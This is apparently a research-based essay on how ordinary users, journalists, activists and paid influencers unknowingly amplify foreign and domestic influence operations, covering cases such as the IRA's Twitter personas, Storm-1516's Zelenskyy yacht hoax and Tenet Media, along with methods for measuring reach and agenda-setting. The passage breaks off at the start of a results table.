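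A 2017 episode shows how such a community builds a story from material that others provide. In August 2016, a photograph of a dazed boy in an ambulance, Omran Daqneesh, drew worldwide sympathy to the besieged city of Aleppo. An air strike by the Syrian government or its allies had reportedly destroyed his home. President Assad reportedly called the photograph fake, but that claim did not spread far at first. In May 2017, a Kuwaiti telephone company released a Ramadan advertisement in which a child actor played Omran as the victim of a suicide bomber. In June, the boy's father told media loyal to Assad that rebels had bombed the house and that others had used his son as propaganda.

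In *Assembling Strategic Narratives*, Wilson, Zhou and Starbird (2018) followed the English-language discussion on Twitter over the next weeks. Activists, journalists and government-funded media combined the new material into a rival account and used it to discredit those who had reported the original one. The advertisement came from a company selling telephone services, and it helped the campaign more than Assad's own denial had.

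Wilson and Starbird found little evidence that anyone directed the campaign from above, but this does not show that no one did. Researchers cannot read the participants' private messages, and an agent who imitates an activist well enough will look like one in the data. Starbird and colleagues concede that a few prominent critics appeared to work for governments or for groups such as Hezbollah, and that they had great difficulty telling them from the other critics.

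### Theories that start in the crowd

The third case can begin without an operator. After a shooting or a terrorist attack, some users claim that it was a hoax performed by "crisis actors", or a "false flag", meaning a real attack for which the authorities are framing the wrong people. Starbird's group has seen such claims since 2013, after the Boston Marathon bombing, the Paris attacks and several American shootings.

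The users work out the theories together. When a gunman attacked the Pulse nightclub in Orlando in 2016, several accounts argued over whether it was a hoax or a false flag, and settled on a false flag because that fitted the emerging evidence better. They did not reconsider their belief that the official version must be untrue.

State media and sympathetic websites join in later. Russia's RT and Sputnik and Iran's PressTV belong to a larger group of sites whose articles combine scattered claims into a single story, which users then repost. In December 2016, many of these sites also carried political material supporting Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin. The theories suit an operator who wants Americans to distrust their press and government, even if the people who invented them had other aims.

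Starbird and colleagues suggest that influence operations may have helped create this way of thinking over several decades. The Soviet story about AIDS makes the idea plausible, but the idea is very hard to test because almost any suspicion of the government could count as a late effect of earlier propaganda.

The label "unwitting amplifier" also fits these users less well than it fits TEN_GOP's audience, because someone who invents a theory is not passing on an operation's message, even if operators later boost the post.

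### The stolen-election claims of 2020

The clearest record of a crowd producing evidence for a political campaign comes from the claims that fraud decided the 2020 US presidential election. This effort was domestic: President Trump, his campaign, partisan media and American voters built it, and Trump made the central accusation openly. People who repeated it were therefore not unwittingly amplifying a hidden foreign source, although many did not know that particular claims were false. *Misleading Ourselves* (2024) uses the term *participatory disinformation* for the process in which witting and unwitting audiences create and spread disinformation with influencers and political elites.

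Trump had been predicting fraud for months, and his campaign had asked supporters to join an "Army for Trump" and look for it. On election day, voters in Chicago and Arizona noticed that the Sharpie pens at their polling stations bled through the ballot paper. Arizona officials had recommended the pens because the ink dries quickly. The bleed-through rarely caused a machine to reject a ballot, and officials counted rejected ballots in other ways.

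The first posts mostly advised people to bring their own pens. That evening a video on Facebook claimed that poll workers were invalidating votes by forcing voters to use Sharpies. After Fox News called Arizona for Joe Biden, the complaint became an accusation that Democrats were cancelling Trump votes. A woman in Arizona with few followers quoted the video, claimed that the state had a massive fraud problem, and received almost 9,000 retweets. She tagged prominent Republicans, hoping they would listen. Some hours later she read a correction on a local news site and deleted her tweets.

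By then the claim could spread without her. The next day Matt Schlapp, a conservative political operative, tweeted that the pens were "apparently" causing ballots to be invalidated, with "more to come". Within about an hour and a half users posted more than 80,000 tweets about it, and two of Trump's sons helped spread the claim. On 5 November a Fox News host listed the pens among suspicious events in several states. Trump had told people what to look for, voters had reported what they thought they had found, and famous supporters had chosen which reports to repeat.

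Another claim began when a user with 86,000 followers wrote that someone had stolen her mother's vote in Michigan. She asked others to check whether they were still registered under an earlier name, and shared the similar stories they sent back as further proof. The claim spread through more than 140,000 tweets, though no evidence ever emerged that anyone had cast her mother's vote. She gained nearly 30,000 followers in about 13 hours before Twitter suspended her account. Gaining followers this way gives users a reason to supply more such claims, at no cost to political leaders.

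According to *Misleading Ourselves*, people also took widespread engagement as evidence that a reported problem was large enough to change the result. The paper describes a form of "frame fixation", in which people hold on to their first explanation and fit new facts into it.

In the early hours after election day, someone outside the TCF Center in Detroit, where officials were counting votes, filmed a man unloading a black case from a van and remarked that it looked like a ballot box. The case held a news crew's camera equipment. Later that day, crowds gathered and pounded on the windows, and security staff covered the glass to protect poll workers and voters' privacy. People who believed the rumour then took the covered windows as proof of a cover-up. In *New Election, Same Old Story*, Prochaska, Bayar and colleagues (2026) use the episode to show how rumours draw on familiar elements.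 They examined 568 rumours from the 2020 and 2022 elections and found that most combined an actor, an object and an action, such as election officials, suitcases of ballots and a cover-up.

Part of that regularity may come from the method, because the researchers relied heavily on ChatGPT to summarise each rumour and told it to concentrate on the actors, claims and alleged actions. But the same parts do recur. Prochaska and colleagues saw rumours about suitcases of ballots and slow counting again in 2022, 2024 and the 2026 primaries, and Trump was still repeating the larger theory before the 2026 midterms. An audience that knows the parts can assemble the next rumour without help, and a foreign operator could use them just as well.

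### Who shares

The largest studies of people who retweeted the IRA come from a group at the University of Southern California. In *Who Falls for Online Political Manipulation?*, Badawy, Lerman and Ferrara (2018) searched 43.7 million election tweets from the seven weeks up to the 2016 vote. Of 5.7 million users, 40,224 had retweeted an IRA account. The researchers classed 38,233 of them as conservative and 1,991 as liberal.

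They then trained a model to distinguish users who had retweeted the IRA from those who had not. Given a random user from each group, it ranked the one who had retweeted the IRA higher about 96 percent of the time. Political ideology was by far the most useful predictor, followed by the number of followers, the number of tweets and the bot score. Users who retweeted the IRA tended to have newer accounts and fewer followers, and they tweeted a lot but wrote little of it themselves. An earlier study, *Analyzing the Digital Traces of Political Manipulation* (Badawy, 2018), reported that conservatives retweeted IRA accounts about 31 times more often than liberals.

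In the seven-week data, just three accounts posing as conservatives, TEN_GOP, Pamela_Moore13 and TheFoundingSon, received 89 percent of the retweets. The study therefore largely describes the audience of those accounts and does not establish that conservatives were far more gullible than liberals. Badawy and colleagues caution that much of the IRA's material was aimed at conservatives and that their results show little about how liberals respond.

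Their measure of ideology adds to the problem. They first labelled users who linked to strongly partisan news sites, then gave every other user the most common label among the accounts connected to that user by retweets. Someone who retweeted little except TEN_GOP could be labelled conservative because of that retweet, and the model would then use the label to predict the same retweet.

When Badawy and colleagues extended their study to the whole of 2016, liberals who had retweeted the IRA outnumbered conservatives by 446,979 to 273,546, reversing the earlier result. The earlier data had contained only 861 original tweets by IRA accounts, all with election keywords. The new data contained more than half a million, and the IRA's left-wing personas had written most of them, often about the police and shootings. Conservatives still produced more tweets, 3.2 times as many in the study's table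 and conclusion, although its abstract gives a figure of about eight. Which side shared more depends on whether one counts users or tweets, and on which of the IRA's posts a study includes.

None of these studies measured what people saw, so none shows how willing they were to share it. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* reports that self-described strong Republicans were exposed to roughly nine times as many IRA posts as Democrats were. Conservatives could therefore have retweeted far more of these posts without being any easier to persuade.

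Luceri, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *The Susceptibility Paradox in Online Social Influence*, try to separate exposure from willingness. They used tweets with links from 2020, about the US election and about COVID-19, so their results concern sharing in general rather than an operation's posts. If *E* is the set of links to which a user was exposed and *A* the set that the user shared, they calculate two rates:

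- influence-driven adoption = |*E* ∩ *A*| / |*E*|, the proportion of the links seen that the user went on to share
- spontaneous adoption = 1 − |*E* ∩ *A*| / |*A*|, the proportion of the links shared that the user had not, as far as the data show, seen before

In the broadest network from the election data, the average user shared 0.7 percent of the links they were presumed to have seen. For 88 percent of the links they shared, the researchers found no earlier exposure. Twitter does not reveal what appears on a person's screen, so the researchers assumed that once users interacted with an account, they saw everything it posted afterward. This rough assumption counts many tweets users never saw, which lowers the first figure, and misses links they found on other websites or from accounts they only read, which raises the second.

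People who often shared what they saw tended to have friends who did the same. Luceri and colleagues counted two users as friends if each had retweeted, quoted or replied to the other. In the election data, the friends' average sharing rate alone accounted for 36 percent of the variation in users' own rates. If the same pattern holds for an operation's posts, an operator who finds one willing sharer has probably found several. The researchers think peer influence is a likely cause, but people also choose friends who resemble them, and this kind of data cannot separate the two.

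### Why they share

Psychologists have asked people about their motives, mostly for sharing false news. Across four studies, *Individual differences in sharing false political information on social media* found that two motives stood out, the desire to attack or manipulate others and the desire to raise awareness. Both appeared to influence accidental as well as deliberate sharing. The most important individual trait in the studies was positive schizotypy, a tendency towards unusual beliefs and experiences that occurs in the general population. A person who wants to raise awareness comes closest to the usual picture of an unwitting amplifier, because they believe they are helping others.

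Most explanations of why people share misinformation include partisanship. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement of the American Psychological Association, cites an analysis in which partisan motives explained sharing better than any other single model. It adds that extreme partisans may pass on a claim they know to be false if it helps their side. *Partisans neither expect nor receive reputational rewards for sharing falsehoods over truth online* reports a result contrary to the popular explanation that they do this to impress their allies.

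These findings apply only partly to influence operations, because their posts may be accurate. People could share @Crystal1Johnson's tweet about Rihanna's award without being drawn to falsehoods or even having poor judgement.

### Reasons of their own

Calling people unwitting may seem condescending if they share what they already believe. Starbird and colleagues take this objection seriously, and cite a tradition of media research in which audiences are not seen as "cultural dupes" who absorb whatever message reaches them. Their own cases support the objection. Black Lives Matter had supporters before the IRA arrived, many critics of the White Helmets were already active in other causes, and the people who debated the Orlando shooting were suspicious without outside prompting.

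Partisans may also have better reasons than their opponents assume. *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information* distinguishes two explanations for why people tend to believe news that favours their own side. Group loyalty may get in the way of accuracy, or the two sides may have different prior knowledge because they have read different things. If the second explanation is right, someone who shares a doubtful story could be reasoning normally from what they know.

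The objection holds if "unwitting" means "without a mind of one's own", but not if it means only that people do not know the source. A woman who has opposed police violence all her life knows why she shares a post against it, but may not know that an employee in St Petersburg wrote it. Some people would have shared the post even if they had known, so in their case the deception made no practical difference. Researchers cannot tell from retweet data how many people this describes. They would have to tell people the source and see what they did next.

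An operation may also strengthen an opinion that someone already held. In all three of their cases, Starbird and colleagues saw users increasingly treat their participation as part of their identity, for example by adding a campaign's hashtags and symbols to their profiles. A person may join with a mild opinion and grow more committed in a community that operators are helping to shape. The researchers only observed these users, though, and people can become more committed to a cause for many other reasons.

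When an operation amplified progressive messages that members of the research team agreed with, the researchers noticed themselves starting to doubt whether it was a problem, or even an operation at all. They could check against Twitter's list of IRA accounts, which ordinary users in 2016 did not have.

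## Influencers, reporters and hired contributors who hide the source

A suspicious reader in 2016 could have scrolled through @TEN_GOP's old posts, but there is much less to check when a similar message comes from a newspaper or a podcast host they have followed for years. Operators therefore try to get people with reputations of their own to repeat their stories. Some of these people do it unpaid, while others take money and may not know where it comes from.

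### Placement, layering and integration

Linvill and Warren divide narrative laundering into three steps borrowed from models of money laundering. In *placement*, operators invent a story and post it somewhere with no visible connection to them. In *layering*, intermediaries repeat it, so that later versions can cite a news site instead of the original post. In *integration*, credible sources and large numbers of real users repeat the story as their own. This version of the concept assumes that someone plans the story's spread, whereas an older version described fringe material that drifted into the mainstream without anyone directing it.

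The operation known as Storm-1516 has used this method most visibly. Linvill and Warren's team at Clemson University identified it in late 2023, and Microsoft named it. It typically produces short videos in which a supposed witness makes an accusation or shows a forged document. Summarizing a Bloomberg investigation, Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* reports more than 190 fabricated stories between August 2023 and the spring of 2026. Over 40 percent targeted Ukraine, and another third concerned elections in other countries. In *400 and Counting*, Maitland and Lee (2025) of NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, attributed 24 false claims about the war in Ukraine that year to Storm-1516, compared with 15 spread by the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik together.

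It is less certain who directs Storm-1516. Western officials told Bloomberg that Russian military intelligence, the GRU, backs the operation. In a report covered by Facta's *Storm-1516, the pro-Russian disinformation operation threatening the public debate* (2025), the French agency Viginum found that people close to the Russian government were involved, but could not confirm the GRU's role.

### The two yachts

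In November 2023 a man calling himself Shahzad Nasir published a YouTube video about President Zelenskyy of Ukraine. He said he had obtained sales agreements showing that two of Zelenskyy's associates, the brothers Boris and Serhiy Shefir, had paid about $75 million for the yachts *Lucky Me* and *My Legacy* as the president's proxies.

The agreements were forgeries. Swann (2024), in *Did Volodymyr Zelenskyy use US aid to buy yachts?*, points out that they carried the name and logo of the Mediterranean Yacht Brokers Association, which had changed its name in 2008. Anyone could download a blank version of the form, dated 2005, for free. Both yachts were still on sale months later, and WNEP published confirmations from the two brokers.

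The Shefirs were a clever choice because their real business ties to Zelenskyy gave the story what Bittman called a rational core. In 2021 the Pandora Papers, a leak of financial records, revealed that Zelenskyy had transferred undisclosed shares in an offshore company to Serhiy Shefir a month before winning the presidency.

Whoever forged the agreements knew the story was false, but it is less clear whether the speaker did. Detector Media, a Ukrainian media watchdog, found no trace of Shahzad Nasir beyond the one YouTube channel and thinks the name is probably invented. Viginum estimates that Storm-1516 recruited people to play whistleblowers, record voiceovers or act in staged scenes for more than half of its operations. These performers know they did not witness anything, but they may not know who wrote the script. In an earlier Storm-1516 video, a woman who claimed to have worked at Cartier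 in New York said that Zelenskyy's wife had spent $1.1 million there. The Italian news site Open found that the woman was a student and salon manager in St Petersburg.

Layering began on 21 November, when an online publication called The Islander reported the purchase. According to Detector Media, one of its founders was Chay Bowes, a correspondent for RT. His job makes the outlet's sympathies plain, but does not prove that anyone there knew the agreements were forged. Senenews, a site in Senegal, followed on 23 November, and nothing published about the yacht story shows why. Payment is one possible reason, because The Nation, the Nigerian site that first carried the Cartier story in English, listed that story alongside other "sponsored content". An employee who handles a sponsored article may know only that somebody has paid for it. Readers who followed a link from social media would not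 have seen the label.

On 24 November the story appeared on DC Weekly, a site that falsely claimed to be a long-established Washington newspaper. Linvill and Warren connected the site to John Mark Dougan, a former American police officer who fled to Russia in 2016, and could not verify any of its 17 listed journalists. The "senior political correspondent" credited with the Cartier story was shown with the face of Judy Batalion, a real author with no connection to the site.

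DC Weekly also needed ordinary news to look genuine. By mid-November it had published more than 40,000 articles, nearly all taken from other outlets. At first the operators copied them almost word for word. From 20 September 2023 they used a language model to rewrite articles, many of them from Fox News. Some of the rewritten articles still had part of the model's instructions at the bottom, including a request for a "cynical tone". *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) found that daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level, and that the rewritten articles were as persuasive as the older ones in a survey experiment. The researchers cannot rule out other changes in the operation at the same time, such as in the number of staff.

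Integration followed within days. On 27 November Clayton Morris, a host of the podcast *Redacted*, told listeners that their taxes were paying for Zelenskyy's luxury. A post on X that day, citing The Islander, drew 4.2 million views. Linvill and Warren's keyword search found more than 40,000 English-language posts about the yachts in the month after the video appeared, though it would also have caught some posts that debunked the story. Nothing suggests that Morris knew of a Russian source. *Redacted* later removed the episode from YouTube and Facebook.

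The story then reached Congress. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene shared it, and in December JD Vance, then a senator and now vice president, went on Steve Bannon's *War Room* to argue against further aid to Ukraine. He said that some people would cut Social Security "so that one of Zelenskyy's ministers can buy a bigger yacht". WNYC Studios' *Russia's Network of Ghost Journalists* includes the clip.

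Meduza and Facta both treat Vance's remark as a repetition of the hoax, which he disputes. In Spectrum News 13 (2024), he said he had been talking about Ukrainian corruption in general, did not accuse Zelenskyy himself, and compared the charge of spreading propaganda to the way people had treated sceptics of the Iraq War. His remark differed from the hoax in that it gave the yacht to an unnamed minister and mentioned no price. But the image of a yacht very probably came from the hoax because, as Warren explains in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), almost nobody on X had mentioned yachts in connection with Zelenskyy before the story appeared. Vance had opposed aid to Ukraine long before then, so the story did not give him his position, and there is no evidence that he knew where it came from.

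When a politician repeats a story, the people who started it can also cite the politician as a more credible source. The U.S.-Ukraine Foundation's *An alarming case study of Russia propaganda* traces a different accusation of Ukrainian corruption from a pro-Russian site in Turkey to Russian state media, then to Microsoft's news aggregator MSN and a member of Congress. Russian state media then cited the member of Congress as proof. The foundation campaigns for Ukraine, so it is hardly neutral, but each stage it describes left a public record.

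### Why operators turned to influencers

The IRA spent years building personas like Jenna Abrams, whereas Storm-1516 mostly relies on people who already have followings. Linvill and Warren (2025), in *Ukraine*, compare this to how companies market their products. Followers trust an influencer they feel connected to, and paying real people can cost less than running a building full of employees.

The main example is a video of men in Ukrainian uniforms shooting and burning a mannequin dressed as a Trump supporter. A newly created account posted it in a Russian-language Discord group in late October 2024. It then spread through a fake Telegram channel and the account of a Ukrainian separatist politician to a Russian state media page. After the US election, the X account @MyLordBebo shared it and received more than 800 reposts. Another pro-Russian account, @OCanonist, posted it 26 minutes later,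 and that post received 26,000 shares and 12.4 million views over the following day.

In October 2023 a probably fake account named Woke Martin spammed MyLordBebo and other right-leaning influencers with links to the Cartier story. MyLordBebo posted a thread about the story the next day, and at the time Linvill and Warren took this as a sign that the spam had worked. By 2025 they believed that MyLordBebo's owner belonged to a network around the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a supposed human rights group that Yevgeny Prigozhin, the businessman behind the IRA, set up in 2021. It is unclear from the posts whether the owner joined the network between the two episodes or had belonged to it all along.

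The experts also differ on how many influencers take money. In 2023 Linvill and Warren thought that most of those who repeated the stories were dupes. Viginum considers it likely that Storm-1516 paid the people and outlets that posted its stories first. Both could be right if the operators pay a few influencers to start a story and others repeat it for free. There is little direct evidence of payment. Viginum's report mentions one man, who ran the X account that first published a video of Haitians supposedly voting illegally in the 2024 US election. He admitted receiving $100 from Simeon Boykov, whom Viginum describes as directly involved in the operation.

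### Reporters looking for ordinary Americans

Professional journalists helped the IRA without payment. News sites often illustrate stories by embedding tweets in them, and the IRA's personas were good at writing short, angry opinions that suited this purpose.

For *The Twitter Exploit* (2018), Josephine Lukito's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison searched 33 major American news outlets for such tweets. According to their summary in the Columbia Journalism Review, they looked for the 100 most retweeted IRA accounts in articles from January 2015 to September 2017. They found 116 articles with at least one IRA tweet. The articles came from 32 of the outlets, including The Washington Post, NPR and USA Today; only Vice had none.

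About 75 of the articles (64.4 percent) used the tweet as a source of opinion. Only 5 percent of the tweets contained misinformation. Lukito, Suk and colleagues (2020) later examined this use more closely in *The Wolves in Sheep's Clothing*, calling it *vox populi*, Latin for "voice of the people". A tweet qualified if the article quoted it for its opinion, presented its author as an everyday Twitter user, and placed it among other tweets that together stood for public sentiment. Most of the embedded IRA tweets met all three conditions.

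A reporter who quoted Jenna Abrams this way believed that Abrams was an American with a view on the news. In about 12 percent of the articles, an IRA account was the only source. To check, a reporter would have had to contact the person behind the account and verify their identity outside Twitter, as the researchers now recommend. Few editors would have asked for that much work on a light article about online reactions.

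Five accounts, including TEN_GOP, Jenna Abrams and Crystal1Johnson, supplied 78 percent of the references. Conservative personas appeared most often in both liberal and conservative outlets. Conservative writers quoted them with approval, while liberal writers quoted them to criticise them. Both kinds of quotation amplified the personas and gave readers a more hostile picture of American politics.

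Lukito's group wrote of a "deep penetration" of the news media, but their numbers don't support so strong a claim. The 116 articles were a tiny fraction of what the 33 outlets published in those 33 months, and the largest number appeared in early 2017, after the election. The true total was higher, because the search left out most of the 2,752 accounts then on Twitter's list and every outlet outside the sample. *Embedding Elites* (2024) found that news articles most often embed tweets to relay the opinions of elites, repeat another outlet's news or cite the outlet's own work. The IRA benefited from a less common practice, using a few tweets from strangers to represent public opinion.

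### Activists who held rallies for the IRA

Some Americans did more for the IRA than share or quote its posts. On 16 February 2018, US prosecutors charged 13 Russians and three organisations, including the IRA, over the campaign. According to the summary in *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds*, the indictment describes invented American personas that communicated with unwitting members of the public and organised political rallies.

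Robert Mueller, the special counsel who brought the charges, described the routine in his final report in 2019. An IRA persona announced a rally online and wrote to its followers. The operators picked someone who showed interest to coordinate the event, usually claiming that the persona could not attend. They then referred journalists to the coordinator and posted pictures after the rally. Prosecutors alleged that, for a series of pro-Trump rallies in Florida in August 2016, the IRA paid one American to build a cage on a flatbed truck and another to play Hillary Clinton in a prison uniform.

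The people at these rallies were real, and presumably most believed the messages on their placards, but they did not know who had proposed the rallies. *Russian Interference in U.S. Presidential Elections* also quotes prosecutors' description of contacts with "unwitting individuals associated with the Trump campaign". Prosecutors did not accuse Trump or his associates of knowingly taking part.

The case has never gone to trial. One of the accused companies, Concord Management and Consulting, sent lawyers to contest the charges. In March 2020, shortly before the trial was due to start, the Justice Department dropped the charges against Concord and a related company, arguing that a trial would expose sensitive information while Concord faced no real punishment. The individual defendants stayed out of reach of American courts, and one of them, Prigozhin, died in a plane crash in 2023. In a related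 prosecution, an American who had sold bank account numbers online, unaware that Russians were among the buyers, pleaded guilty to identity fraud.

The main allegations nevertheless have support outside the courtroom. The Senate Intelligence Committee, in a bipartisan report, found that the IRA had tried to harm Clinton's chances and help Trump at the Kremlin's direction. In 2022 Prigozhin publicly said he had interfered in American elections, though he had reasons to boast. The allegations about individual rallies rest mostly on records that investigators collected and interviews in which some participants confirmed their part.

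### The freelance writers of Peace Data

In 2020 people linked to the IRA tried to hire journalists through Peace Data, a site that presented itself as an independent news outlet and published left-leaning articles on war, corruption and human rights. Posing as editors with AI-generated profile photographs, they offered paid work to real freelancers, who received commissions and correspondence much as they would from any small publication.

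The freelancers wrote fluent English, which Russian operators still struggle with and ask ChatGPT to help them produce. They also knew the subject and had names that a reader could look up. Several told reporters afterwards that they had not known who was behind the site. The pandemic had made other work scarce, and they had little reason to investigate an editor who answered e-mails and paid on time.

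On 1 September 2020, following a tip from the FBI, Facebook removed 13 accounts and two pages connected with Peace Data. It attributed them to people associated with the IRA's past activity and described the freelancers as unwitting. Graphika, which analysed the network, found that it had attracted very little attention in English. Peace Data denied the accusation. Facebook, the FBI and Graphika support the attribution, but it has not been tested in court, and outsiders cannot inspect all the evidence.

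### The commentators of Tenet Media

RT once addressed Americans openly. Its channel played in Washington bars and employed the former CNN host Larry King (Michigan Public, 2024). RT claimed to be independent, but anyone who worked for it could find out that the Russian government funded it.

In September 2024, US prosecutors accused two RT employees, Kostiantyn Kalashnikov and Elena Afanasyeva, of sending nearly $10 million through foreign shell companies to a company in Tennessee. Prosecutors did not name the company, but its details matched Tenet Media, which published videos by well-known right-wing commentators. The company had posted almost 2,000 videos, which had more than 16 million views on YouTube.

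According to the indictment, Tenet's two founders knew that the money was Russian and called their backers "the Russians" in private messages. But at least two of the commentators believed that it came from Eduard Grigoriann, a fictitious wealthy European banker. One of them asked about the investor and received a one-page profile of him. One contract offered $400,000 a month for four videos a week, plus a signing bonus.

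Most of the time, Tenet's commentators could apparently say what they liked, which is consistent with what they have said themselves. In one alleged exchange, after gunmen attacked a concert hall near Moscow in March 2024, Afanasyeva asked Tenet to suggest that Ukraine and the United States were behind it, although the Islamic State had claimed responsibility. One of the founders replied that a commentator was happy to cover the subject.

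These allegations have not been tested at trial. Prosecutors charged the two RT employees with conspiring to launder money and to break the law that requires foreign agents to register. Both were at large when the charges became public. The indictment did not charge the founders or the commentators. Several commentators said they were victims of the scheme and had kept control of their shows. Tenet stopped operating soon afterwards. In February 2025 the Justice Department restricted criminal cases under the registration law to conduct resembling traditional espionage, which makes further prosecutions of this kind less likely.

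### Paid, sincere and incurious

Someone who takes the money without asking who is behind it is harder to place on the scale from knowing to not knowing than the commentator who asked about Grigoriann. A fee far above the usual rate is itself a reason to wonder who is paying, and someone who chooses to ignore it is less innocent than a freelancer with an ordinary commission.

The American criminal law doctrine of wilful blindness could apply to some of these people. It lets a court treat defendants as knowing a fact if they believed it was probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. Carelessness is not enough. To apply the test, investigators need private messages or testimony that show what the person suspected, which researchers who study public posts rarely have.

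Viginum found that Storm-1516 mainly approaches people who already agree with its message. An influencer paid for an opinion they have held for years doesn't have to say anything they think is false, so they may never feel the need to ask who is paying. The money may not change what they say, but it may let them say it more often or stay in a business they would otherwise have had to leave.

People who know who is sponsoring them may still be misled, and so may their followers. In September 2026, a group of young foreigners toured the Russian-occupied part of Ukraine's Donetsk region on an all-expenses-paid trip, and their hosts encouraged them to share what they saw. *The foreign influencers helping Russia sell its occupation* (Hourani, 2026) describes Instagram videos in which they release white doves and walk through Mariupol's theatre, rebuilt after Russian forces destroyed it in 2022.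 They almost certainly knew which side was hosting them, so they were not unwitting in the way the Peace Data writers were. But they may have believed what their hosts told them, and a follower who saw only a video of the doves might not have known that anyone had paid for the trip.

The man who took $100 to post the video of the supposed Haitian voters knew who had paid him, but his admission does not show whether he knew that Boykov was working for a Russian operation. He ran his own account, and the operators had bought one post on it. Without his admission, a researcher would probably have counted him among the many ordinary users arguing about the election.

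## What the amplification achieves

In late August 2026, X announced that it had found a bot farm of about 200,000 accounts while investigating suspected Chinese influence operations. DiResta (2026), in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*, recalls that analysts of such networks constantly had to stress that "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact". The number of accounts shows that the farm took considerable effort, but not whether anyone outside it read the posts or changed their mind because of them.

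The effort and impact of an influence operation include at least four outcomes. Its *output* is what its own accounts and websites publish. Its *reach* is the number of real people who see the material or pass it on. It may also change *what people talk about* or *what they believe or do*. Operators can succeed at one of these and fail at the rest.

Meduza reports that Storm-1516 produced fake stories in the first quarter of 2026 at twice the rate of a year earlier, a figure that measures only output. Wack and colleagues measured output and persuasion on the fake newspaper DC Weekly, but their survey showed people the articles, so it could not show how many readers would have found them on their own. *IO Factory* (2026), a framework for simulating AI-enabled campaigns, separately records what simulated operators publish, what simulated citizens come across and how much their opinions then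 change. Researchers can seldom observe all of these stages in the same operation when real people are involved.

### The Breakout Scale

Researchers who expose an operation usually don't know what its operators wanted to achieve, and they have no quick way to question its audience. Ben Nimmo, then director of investigations at Graphika, designed the Breakout Scale for this situation. Brookings' *The Breakout Scale* sets out six categories, based on what outsiders can observe as soon as the material appears:

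1. The content stays within one community on one platform.
2. It spreads either in one community across several platforms, or across several communities on one platform.
3. It spreads across several platforms and reaches several communities.
4. Mainstream media outside social media repeat it.
5. Celebrities, political candidates or other high-profile people repeat it.
6. It triggers a policy response or some other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

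Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* explains that an analyst can assign a category on the scale without measuring any change in the people an operation targets. OpenAI's *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (2024) applied the scale to five operations that had used the company's models, and none scored above Category Two. OpenAI named one of them "Zero Zeno", partly because so few people engaged with it.

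The scale measures reach, and does so fairly coarsely. Under its rules, the yacht story reached Category Five when Representative Greene shared it. The IRA arguably reached it too when Jack Dorsey retweeted @Crystal1Johnson, although one of those tweets only congratulated Rihanna. A single famous person sharing a post can raise an operation's category, however the audience responds. Category Six also oddly combines policy responses, which require that somebody noticed the operation, with calls for violence, which an operator can write without anyone reading them.

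### Posting to almost nobody

Many operations never get far up the scale. On 26 October 2022, Twitter gave researchers data on six fake networks that had tweeted about that year's US midterm elections. It had found technical links to China in three of them and to Iran in the other three. DiResta, Cryst and colleagues analysed the networks for the Stanford Internet Observatory and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab in *Assessing Inauthentic Networks Commenting on the US Midterms*.

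The six networks had produced 705,864 tweets, and 592,333 of them (84 percent) received no likes. @TEN_GOP, by comparison, had averaged more than 550 retweets per tweet. People often read a tweet without liking it, so the lack of likes doesn't prove that nobody saw the networks' tweets. One tweet attracted 31,303 engagements, but DiResta reports that real Americans overwhelmingly dominated the conversations the networks were trying to join.

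Doppelgänger's operators lacked an audience in October 2026, so they supplied the engagement themselves. According to Alethea, their fake personas posted in three synchronised waves between 7 and 9 October. They told Americans and Israelis that support for Israel was collapsing in both US parties, and told French readers that President Macron was spending their money on Ukraine. Many of the posts linked to fake articles on copies of the Israeli site Walla! and the French publications *Le Parisien* and *Le Point*.

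Most of the accounts that quoted these posts were created on 5 October. They added no text and placed each quote-post as a reply beneath popular posts by politicians, news outlets and sports accounts. Alethea calls this technique "Invisible Ink" because monitoring tools that search for keywords miss replies that contain no words. The accounts produced about 80 quote-posts a minute. By 10 October, X's suspensions had left about 38,000 of the estimated 150,000 visible.

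The quote-posts were more of the operation's own output, not a sign that somebody had found the posts interesting enough to share. Each reply drew very few views, and the original posts drew little authentic engagement. Alethea, which sells this kind of analysis, is more concerned about the cloned websites. The operators had kept them in reserve for 17 months and could use them again.

Those websites could also reach people without anyone sharing them. Google had indexed the fake articles, and Alethea warns that AI chatbots might cite them. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested whether two language models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, would repeat claims from sites that the Kremlin directs or that follow its line. About 70 percent of each model's 128 answers repeated contested or false claims from such sites. The researchers chose subjects with little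 or no mainstream coverage, so the rate for ordinary questions is probably much lower. They did not measure how many people ask about such subjects.

### Eleven stories about Zelenskyy

Storm-1516 has had more success, and its stories provide the best evidence so far that an operation can change what people talk about. In *State-sponsored agenda setting*, Warren, Linvill and Saucier (2026) followed 11 of these stories, released between July 2023 and December 2024. Each claimed that President Zelenskyy or his wife, Olena Zelenska, had bought a luxury, such as the yachts, the Cartier jewellery, a Bugatti or a vineyard in France. The researchers used agenda-setting theory, which holds that media coverage influences which subjects people consider important and which aspects of them they discuss.

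The stories were unusually easy to trace. Hardly anyone had mentioned Cartier together with Zelenskyy before the operators did, and it is difficult to discuss the story without using the word. For each story, the researchers wrote a keyword search and counted the matching posts on X that also mentioned Zelenskyy or Zelenska. They then divided this number by all posts that mentioned either of them. They did this for the four weeks before a story's release, the week that began on the day of release, and the four weeks after that. Eleven stories and nine weeks gave them 99 observations, to which they fitted this model:

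*y*ᵢₜ = *a*ᵢ + *B*₀Week0 + *B*₁Week1 + *B*₂Week2 + *B*₃Week3 + *B*₄Week4 + *e*ᵢₜ

Here *y*ᵢₜ is the share of the conversation that was about story *i* in week *t*, and *a*ᵢ is the story's average share before its release. Each *B* is the average change from that starting level in a particular week, where Week 0 is the week of release, and *e*ᵢₜ is the variation the model doesn't explain. The researchers ran the same model on two other measures, the share of posts that implied Zelenskyy was corrupt and the share of Google searches about Zelenskyy that contained a story's keywords.

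| | Before release | Week of release | One week later | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
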